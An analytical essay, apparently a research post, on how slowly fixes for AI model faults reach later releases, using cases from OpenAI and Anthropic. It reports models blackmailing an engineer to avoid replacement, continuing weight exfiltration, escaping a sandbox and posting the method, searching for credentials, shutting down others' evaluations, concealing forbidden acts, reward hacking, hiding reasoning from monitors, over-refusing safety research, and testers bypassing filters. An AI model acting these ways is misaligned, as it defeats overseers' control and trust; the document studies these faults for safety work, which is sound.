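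A leak about a later model suggests a longer gap. On 26 August 2026, iXBT's *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* (2026) reported an anonymous insider's claim that OpenAI had finished pretraining Bel, a very large network intended as the base for the models after GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days later. If the claim is true, OpenAI had made all its decisions about Bel's main pretraining before the public had used Astra. Any fault users found in Astra that only different pretraining data could fix would have to wait for the base after Bel.

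OpenAI's figures are consistent with part of the leak. In November 2026 it published scores for how well its base models predict text they were not trained on. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that one internal model scored better than GPT-6.2. OpenAI therefore had a stronger base model than any it had released. If that model is Bel, it had already gone unreleased for nearly three months when GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November.

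### What GPT-5 suggests about where the time goes

The final run can be a fairly small part of the effort. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing than its immediate predecessor, a first for the GPT series. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much computing on pretraining as on post-training. From about September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older model that needed $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

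OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or to a larger model, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments, which run slowly on large models, and good data, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, competitors were pulling ahead. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. The long, expensive training run had committed OpenAI to an approach that a rival overtook.

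OpenAI's spending also suggests this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that training GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million. Much of the rest must have gone to experiments and other models.

This should mostly shorten the lag. If the time goes on post-training experiments and data, a developer can still apply many of the lessons of model N long after pretraining ends. A smaller base model is also easier to replace. On the same chips, a tenth of the computing takes about a tenth of the time, so a 90-day run would take nine days. That makes the claim that a developer can't easily redo pretraining much weaker, although the team would also have to repeat the post-training.

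Epoch expected the saving to be temporary, and pretraining does seem to have become important again in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* scores models by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. But thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how perplexity was measured, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

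The scores also cast doubt on Miraflow's description of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 as repeated post-training of one base, because the pretraining score improved at GPT-5.3. If OpenAI did change the pretraining for that release, it had a chance to include a pretraining fix only 56 days after GPT-5.2, though it may not have had one ready.

Post-training could itself become slow. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke discusses a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In reinforcement learning, the model has to perform a task before a grader can score it, so longer tasks should mean longer training. A run of 200 consecutive rounds, each waiting for a ten-hour task to finish, would last 83 days however many chips the developer had. Goedecke observes that progress has not slowed as this argument predicts, and teams can shorten the run by grading partial work or letting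 rounds overlap. But if teams can't avoid the wait, fixes to reinforcement learning will start to have lead times like those for pretraining.

### Retraining when AI does the research

The need to train new models also delays improvements in capability. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the months needed to train each new system would hold this back.

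He measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. His very rough estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or above ten. When the pace doubles, developers must also train new models in half the time, or retraining will hold back the faster research. They can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally smart model with half the computing, instead of a smarter model with the same computing. This halves the training time if the work divides well among the chips. Five doublings therefore become six, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling of efficiency, retraining would raise the number to two, and acceleration would take about twice as long.

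This analysis assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as research sped up. Davidson also built a simple numerical model in which AI takes over research suddenly, while runs are still long. It starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025 and calculates how many months pass before capabilities become infinite, which is an impossible but convenient end point for comparing cases.

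| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months with no retraining | With a 30-day initial run | With a 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With three doublings, the explosion takes 5 months without retraining, 16 months with a 100-day initial training run, and 10 months with a 30-day one. Davidson started from about 100 days because he estimated that a leading model in 2025 took about three months to train.

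Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the analysis that turns five doublings into six simplifies by treating research and retraining as happening in sequence. In practice, Davidson says, researchers keep improving software while the next model trains. That overlap would reduce the delay in capability gains, but it would not get a new pretraining method or a safety fix into a model that had already finished pretraining.

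So a long run slows down both capability and repair. When Davidson leaves retraining out, he means improvements a developer can make to an existing model, such as better prompting, better tools and perhaps fine-tuning. Some repairs are just as quick. The danger is greatest if capability can advance through these quicker improvements while the important repairs need a new base model.

### When runs and release intervals both shrink

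Whether shorter runs reduce the lag depends on what happens to the release interval. For a pretraining fix, divide the lead time L into the length of the run, P, and the gap between the end of the run and release, G. The lag formula then becomes:

j = ⌈(D + G)/R + P/R⌉

If a developer halves both the length of its training runs (P) and the time between releases (R), P/R stays the same. But (D + G)/R doubles, because D + G, the time needed to find faults, fix them, post-train and test, doesn't change.

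The next table uses the invented developer again, with a four-month run, a three-month gap after it and a three-month repair time. Every release in this example has a new base model, and all times are in months.

| Case | P | G | D | R | Lag in releases | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Run at the 8.6-month limit | 8.6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
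| Run halved | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Run and interval halved | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Run and interval cut to a quarter | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Halving the length of the training run, with no other change, shortens the lag by one release. If the developer uses the saved time to release twice as often, the fix still reaches the public after eight months, but four releases late instead of two. With one-month runs and monthly releases, the lag is seven releases. Nearly all of it comes from the work before and after the run, so even an instant run would save only one more month.

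Shorter runs are also quicker to repeat, an advantage the formula leaves out because it assumes that nobody restarts a run. A developer that discovers a serious fault can repeat a one-month run with a delay of one month, plus the time for post-training. But *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* points out that a longer run gives researchers more time to inspect a model while it trains, so they may catch some of its faults before anyone uses it.

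OpenAI's release dates allow a rough estimate of how much time it has to apply one model's lessons to the next. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 133 days later. Suppose Astra was the next model with a new base, its pretraining took 90 days, as Grok 3's training did, and another 30 days passed before release. If a fault in GPT-5.5 needed different pretraining data, OpenAI would have had to find the fault and fix the data within 13 days of releasing GPT-5.5 for Astra to benefit. If 60 days passed between pretraining and release instead of 30, Astra's pretraining would have begun 17 days before GPT-5.5 came out. If GPT-5.6, released between the two, also had a new base, the intervals between new bases were even shorter.

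## What can be repaired after pretraining

Many repairs don't require changing the pretraining data, so a developer can often make them after the deadline for changing that data has passed. The quickest is a deployment patch, which takes hours or days. New fine-tuning examples take longer, since the team has to write them, train on them and test the result. A change to the RL environments takes longer still, because the model needs many more attempts to learn from it, and new pretraining data take the longest.

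Step 4 of the argument, that a developer can't cheaply redo the stage that needs the fix, is clearly true when the fix requires new pretraining data. Published cases suggest that it is usually false for quicker fixes, although developers sometimes run out of time for those too.

### Patches outside the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had recognized the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the repair was complete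 about four days after the full release.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

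The rollback was quick because OpenAI had a recent version without the fault and lost little by going back to it. A developer can't do this when every version has the same fault. To release the update's improvements, such as fresher data, engineers still had to work out which changes had caused the fault, but they didn't need a new base model. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, so a corrected reward signal could go into the next one. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process, where they could help with every later model.

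Anthropic used a patch to cover a fault for longer in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 is generally available with extra filters, while Mythos 5 has some of those filters removed and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how they handled simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Another Claude model played the user over several turns, and Anthropic counted the conversations in which the tested model responded appropriately throughout.

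| Model | Without a system prompt | With the Claude app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% | – |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored lower than the three older models, but with the prompt in place it scored higher than the two that Anthropic could compare it with. The margins of error in the first column are 9 to 14 points either way, so some of the decline could be chance. But Anthropic's policy experts also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 in this area. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, advice that clinicians dispute, and was more likely than Mythos Preview to bring up a diagnosis the user had not mentioned.

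Before the release, Anthropic rewrote the app's system prompt. The new wording made both habits rarer and partly corrected replies that supported a user's avoidance of professional help. It did less to correct replies that endorsed self-harm as an effective way to cope, which Anthropic says it may address when it trains future models. The prompt applies only in Anthropic's own app, so companies that build products on the model get the original behaviour unless they write similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages.

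Anthropic had flagged the advice about substitutes in earlier system cards, yet the habit became more common in this model. This is the kind of recurrence the argument predicts, but a closed training stage may not be the cause, since fine-tuning examples on this subject would not require a new base model. The patch may have made retraining less urgent, because a team with other problems to fix has less reason to spend time on the weights once 96 per cent of test conversations in the app go well.

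Filters can also limit the use of a dangerous skill that remains in the weights. Fable 5 has Mythos 5's hacking skills, but classifiers screen for requests that would use them, and in Anthropic's apps they pass such requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. An automated attacker built by Anthropic got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Filters are easy to change, and Anthropic altered one new filter within two days of the launch. But they can also be bypassed. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours, although after about two more days they still couldn't reliably make the model carry out a long attack.

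### Repairs to a model still in training

Fine-tuning can repair a serious fault before release. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested early versions and found that they would obey many clearly harmful system prompts. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Apollo Research also tested an early version and advised Anthropic against deploying it, even internally.

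While investigating the problem, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It doesn't think this was the sole cause, and it needed several changes to its fine-tuning to correct the behaviour. Early versions had nearly always complied when a system prompt asked them to deceive customers, for example by selling sham medical products. The released model complied much less often, at about the same rate as earlier Claude models. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's own tests on the final version, but it saw similar improvement in comparable scenarios. In the lag formula, D was negative and N itself received the fix.

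A developer can run out of time for post-training too, as another fault in the same model shows. Opus 4 seldom tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer, but if it believed that such an attempt had already begun, it would generally continue. Anthropic knew about the fault before release and had a way to train against it, but added that training so late that the fault was still largely present when the model came out. The company judged the risk acceptable because it expected its security to stop a model of that ability from escaping.

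Anthropic had more success with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. The company introduced a 24-hour testing period before staff could use the model as an internal agent. Researchers ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no evidence of consistent harmful aims, and recommended going ahead. According to Anthropic, the most worrying behaviour appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring.

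There were a few dozen significant incidents. When a tester asked one early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message, it did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Other versions searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When a researcher wanted to stop a single evaluation, the model also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, the model tried to conceal something it appeared to know was forbidden.

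Anthropic had already seen related behaviour during RL. In about 0.01 per cent of training episodes, the model got round network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. But the researchers couldn't tell how this would carry over to real work. The 24-hour test missed the problem partly because it was rare and occurred in long sessions, which are hard to imitate with automated testers. The short deadline also encouraged staff to look for the most blatant failures.

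Anthropic then changed the training. As Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains, it added RL environments that tempt the model into four kinds of misconduct and penalise it for giving in:

- acquiring permissions it should not have
- destructive cleaning up
- destructive ways round an obstacle
- going well beyond the assigned task.

In some versions, the model has already misbehaved in the record, so it learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse. The environments reward the model only for avoiding the misconduct. Anthropic didn't reward finishing the task because that could have taught the model to commit the same misconduct less visibly.

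Repairs like these can easily look more effective than they are if a team trains on material too close to its own tests. Anthropic therefore keeps three sets of material apart. It reserves its monitoring and audits as a final check and never trains on them directly. When they reveal a problem, engineers build a small, fixed test that re-creates it and use that test to compare possible repairs. The training data comes from a third source. For Mythos Preview, the engineers were stricter. They developed the new environments without checking them against any evaluation, and did not try to copy the settings where staff had seen the failures. If later versions behaved better in those settings, they must have generalised from somewhat different situations.

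The final version behaved much better. Anthropic saw no severe misbehaviour of the earlier kind and no clear case of a cover-up. Staff still complained that the model continued tasks when it should have waited for a person, and it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Outside testers found that when the record showed it already sabotaging a safeguard, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Another error, which exposed the chain of thought to grading code in about 8 per cent of RL episodes, may have affected its reasoning.

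Anthropic adjusted the training at several points, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new environments. But the case shows that a developer can add a fix to a stage that has already begun. The fix was in time because Anthropic's employees encountered the failures before the public did. If the model had gone straight to the public, the same environments could not have been used before N+1.

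### The blackmail repair

Anthropic took much longer to deal with another fault it found in Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of this was having an affair. In 84 per cent of trials, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time in experiments of this kind, and that models from other developers did so too.

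*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, considers three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered the situation. In the last case, the model would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

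They concluded that this last explanation was largely right. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the blackmail tests had the model use software tools. A scaled-down version of the post-training, run on a smaller model, reduced the misbehaviour slightly and then stopped helping. This result fits a gap in the training better than a faulty reward, which should have made the misbehaviour more common.

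Although the fault seemed to come from pretraining, Anthropic tried to correct it in post-training. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Engineers then regenerated the answers so that the model discussed its values and its reasons for refusing. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data of the same kind reduced it to about 1 per cent.

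Anthropic matched the result of 85 million tokens of imitation tests with only 3 million tokens of a very different dataset. In this dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers carefully. The model is not tempted itself and uses no tools. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When engineers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written statement of the values it wants the model to have), the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

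Release dates, as listed by Epoch AI, show how long these repairs took to reach users.

| Month | Release | Training against blackmail | Result on the blackmail tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No effective repair | Up to 96% for Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Neither later treatment | – |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Imitation tests | Near zero |
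| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Imitation tests | Zero |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Broader methods | Zero |

If we count the two models of May 2025 together as N, the narrow treatment first appeared in N+2, four months after N, and the broader one in N+4, six months after N. Within the Opus line alone, the broader treatment arrived two releases after the May model.

Most of the delay was probably repair time. Anthropic knew about the blackmail before it released Opus 4, but it didn't know the cause or which repairs would work outside the tests. It says the repair took several months to develop. Opus 4.5 came out 186 days after Opus 4, so D and L together can't have exceeded that. If the fine-tuning data for Opus 4.5 had to be ready a month before release, the repair could have taken as long as five months. Anthropic would have needed most of that time for research even if it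 had never trained two models at once.

If the repair had needed different pretraining data, it would likely have come too late for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic finished pretraining that model before it published its blackmail study in June 2025, about a month after releasing Opus 4. A lesson from the public's use of Opus 4 would have had to arrive within weeks to affect even the end of the pretraining run. But Haiku 4.5 wasn't released to the public until October, which left time for a repair in post-training.

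### Does later training remove a fault or hide it?

A perfect score can be misleading when the training data resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in the test scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. They consider training on data that resemble a test risky because it makes the test less useful without doing much about the wider problem. Haiku 4.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the problem was fixed, while the same score is much better evidence for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic never trained that model on the imitation tests.

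A mistake in Opus 4's pretraining data also shows how a fault can persist. The data included about 150,000 transcripts from a published Anthropic experiment in which models believed that a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, had influenced their training. The transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fiction. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes wrote as if the story were true, especially when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting.

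Anthropic responded by fine-tuning the model on prompts from the experiment, training it towards the answers of an older model that had never seen the transcripts. This largely ended the behaviour, but Anthropic still couldn't rely on its tests based on that experiment when it examined Opus 4. Removing the transcripts from Opus 4's training would have meant pretraining it again. Anthropic began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out of later pretraining data.

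Something similar may be true of the blackmail repair. When researchers gave the AI in a test scenario a name other than Claude, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the character called Claude more than it had changed the model's expectations about AI systems in general. Later models have a related weakness. Even Opus 4.5 answers differently depending on whether it is asked what Claude believes or what the model itself believes.

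To reach those deeper expectations, Kutasov and colleagues took a finished base model and trained it further on synthetic documents that resemble pretraining data, including discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters behaving well. The stories were unrelated to blackmail. They then gave the model a short round of ordinary fine-tuning so that it could hold a conversation. With a large collection of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

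This method lies between fine-tuning and new pretraining. It changes what the model has learned about the world in the same way pretraining does, but with very little text. One of the story collections had about 30 million tokens, while Olmo 3's main pretraining run used up to nearly 200,000 times as many. A developer could therefore use the method months after the pretraining data was frozen.

The researchers tested whether later RL would undo the benefit, using four copies of a small model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had trained on the constitution documents first, followed by generic examples, examples about avoiding harm, or examples of the model explaining its values. All four then went through the same kind of RL, and the copies that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout.

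The researchers chose RL environments that taught the model to avoid harm, which made it easier for the benefit to survive. Much of the RL for commercial models also covers coding and other work, where the reward may conflict with good behaviour. Anthropic has used these methods in every released model since Opus 4.5, and those models still score zero on the blackmail tests, so some of the benefit probably survives the full process. But none of these experiments repeated pretraining with different text, so they can't show how a repaired model would compare with one that never had the fault.

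Anthropic considers leftovers from pretraining less dangerous than faults that post-training has rewarded. It says in its Alignment Risk Update that it has no reason to expect such leftovers to be consistent across situations or part of a plan, although it can't be sure that training has suppressed all of them in every setting. That view is reasonable for today's models, but it is less reassuring if future models work for long periods in untested settings, because even an inconsistent fault has more chances to appear. A later Anthropic study of behaviour other than blackmail found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript in simulated workplaces.

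### How much faster repairs could become

How long a repair takes depends heavily on whether engineers understand the cause. When a Claude model began refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic found that an imbalance between two existing datasets had made the model wary of prompts written in a certain style. The imbalance was simple to correct. But Anthropic has deliberately left some behaviour alone, such as a model reporting its users' wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hasn't done the research needed for a sound repair. For a fault like that, D has no upper limit until somebody decides to work on it.

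AI could shorten the research. Claude already wrote and revised much of the training data in the blackmail repair, and Kutasov and colleagues regard rapid trials of many datasets as one of the most important parts of their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives the repair work itself to AI systems. If that works reliably, D could shrink to little more than the time needed for training and testing, at least for faults that researchers can already measure. But researchers would still have to choose the right measurement. An automated researcher given only the original blackmail tests might quickly have found the treatment used for Sonnet 4.5 and stopped there, because the score was already close to zero.

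## How reused data, graders and code carry faults forward

Repairing the weights of model N will not keep a fault out of N+1 if the fault came from something the developer reuses. Faults can pass from one model to the next through a shared base model, text that earlier models wrote, graders, or task environments and the code that runs them. Each of these has its own freeze point, so how late a repair arrives depends partly on which of them carried the fault. Reuse can also carry a fault through several models before anyone notices it.

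### What successive models share

Releases made from one base model share its faults, such as the tendency to blackmail that Anthropic traced to pretraining. A new base model doesn't necessarily remove these faults, because developers reuse much of their pretraining text, probably including the science fiction that the previous base learned from.

Developers also have existing models write or revise training examples for new ones, which is cheaper than paying people to do it. The new model learns to imitate these examples, including any faults in them.

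A faulty grader produces the same bad habit in every model trained with it, whatever the base model. Correcting the grader protects later models, but it doesn't remove the habit from text that earlier models produced for training.

Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole in its training environment to score highly without doing the task as intended. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments and fixed many problems, but it missed some. During the run it saw a kind of reward hacking it knew from earlier runs. Anthropic also tested its monitoring on a set of realistic hacks, and the monitoring caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to rate them as severe. One that it didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. A loophole like that could stay in use for several generations, because it produces high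 scores and the monitoring doesn't reliably flag it.

### The goblin case

The best-documented fault to pass through several releases is a trivial one. OpenAI's models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the company explained why in *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the investigation to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

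A word can become almost three times as common and still be rare. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* implausibly claims that by March 2026 the habit was showing up in almost every conversation. In *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a tester describes spending about an hour on simple one-question chats with OpenAI's models without getting a single mention of goblins.

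OpenAI investigated again after it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and its staff and users noticed a bigger increase. It found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as an average response without it. The personality's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained some of the difference.

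To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had given to the same task during RL, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked these mentions during training, both with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. The model had learned the habit with the prompt and carried it over to responses without it.

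Reused outputs could then strengthen the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often in later attempts. When OpenAI used such attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model became still more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

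OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. It needed both changes because the old examples could have taught the habit to a new model even with a corrected grader.

But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the root cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the prompt there. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of these or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. Users discovered it after the release, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT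 developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The habit was still in the weights, and OpenAI then published a command for running Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wanted the goblins back.

Other researchers can now study this kind of spread under controlled conditions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes how researchers built a training set by giving a small open model a prompt modelled on Nerdy, with an added instruction to mention goblins. The model answered 10,000 ordinary requests. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it replied with ancient goblin wisdom about the stars. The researchers kept only the answers that mentioned goblins.

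### What the dates show

With GPT-5.1 as model N, OpenAI released at least four successors before it could have trained one with the fix.

| Date | Event | Did OpenAI have a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 released, first complaints | No |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 released | No |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex released | No |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 released, bigger increase noticed | No |
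| Mid-March 2026 | Nerdy personality retired | Possibly |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 released | Probably, but too late for this model |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 released | Yes |

OpenAI gives no exact date for the fix. Suppose it was ready on 15 March, about 120 days after GPT-5.1 came out, so D is 120. GPT-5.5 was released 39 days later without the fix, so the lead time L for the relevant stage must have been more than 39 days. The four releases after GPT-5.1 averaged about 40 days apart. If L was 50 days, the lag is (120 + 50)/40, or 4.25, which rounds up to 5 and makes GPT-5.6 the first release that could have had the fix. If the fix wasn't ready until 10 April, the dates would imply only that L was more than 13 days.

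Overlapping training runs explain only part of this lag. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all came out before OpenAI knew the cause, so they would have lacked the fix under any training schedule. Only GPT-5.5 missed it because of the overlap. If OpenAI had traced the cause within a month of GPT-5.1's release, with the same 50-day lead time, the fix could have reached GPT-5.3-Codex, the second successor. The first increase didn't seem worth much effort, and that probably left more releases without the fix than the training schedule did.

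The case fits the argument much better if GPT-5.4 is model N. On that reading, OpenAI needed perhaps ten days to find a fix, but N+1 was already in training, so N+2 was the first model that could benefit from it.

OpenAI doesn't say which stage of GPT-5.5's training had begun. If it was pretraining, there may still have been time to clean the fine-tuning data, where OpenAI later found many mentions of creatures. If post-training was already well under way, OpenAI would have had to repeat the fine-tuning and the RL that followed it. It might have done that for a dangerous fault, but a prompt instruction was a sensible way to handle mentions of goblins. So although the fix missed GPT-5.5, it may have been possible to include it.

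It is also unclear whether later models had the habit. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a goblin count for GPT-5.6 or any later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions of that model, covers harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and dangerous capabilities, but has no test for verbal habits. It also shows that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT used for everyday conversations, in May and June. Either update could have included the fix. If so, some GPT-5.5 users received it before GPT-5.6 existed.

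### An error that nobody noticed

An error in Mythos Preview's RL exposed its chain of thought to grading code. Like the goblin problem, this error affected more than one model, but it was more serious. Developers read the chain of thought for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. If a grader can also read it and gives lower scores when the model admits to cheating, the model may learn to cheat without admitting it. Anthropic therefore tries to keep this text away from its graders.

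The error was present in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic isn't sure what effect the error had, but says it may have made Mythos Preview somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being caught, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of cases with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Its greater general capability could also explain the rise. In a separate test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. If it had been hiding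 useful information in its choice of words, the paraphrase should have hurt its performance.

Outside critics thought Anthropic should have caught the error much earlier. They estimated that noticing it in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. They suggested, among other things, reading exactly what the graders had received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that such a sample contains none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Anthropic gives the 8 per cent figure only for Mythos Preview, so a sample from the earlier models might have been less likely to include an affected episode. Whoever read the sample would also have to know what to look for.

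A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. For such rare errors, the critics proposed an automated check that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and tests whether the score changes. They also argued that after this smaller error, Anthropic should have reworked its process so that reasoning could not leak to graders again.

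One commenter replied that the larger error probably did no harm. In office work or computer use, the grader should score whether the model finished the task, regardless of its reasoning. If the reasoning didn't affect the score, the model would have nothing to learn from it. The critics answered that developers often include general rules of conduct in a grader's instructions, and a grader with such rules would naturally penalise a stated plan to misbehave. Even a grader told to judge only the result might mark a model down for saying it planned to cheat.

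Anthropic's own account partly supports the critics. Anthropic says the code with access to the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which are graders trained to predict which answers people would prefer. An admission of cheating is much more likely to affect their scores than the result of a program that checks whether a file is in the right folder. Anthropic says this would have put some pressure on the reasoning, but it hasn't published how often preference models were involved.

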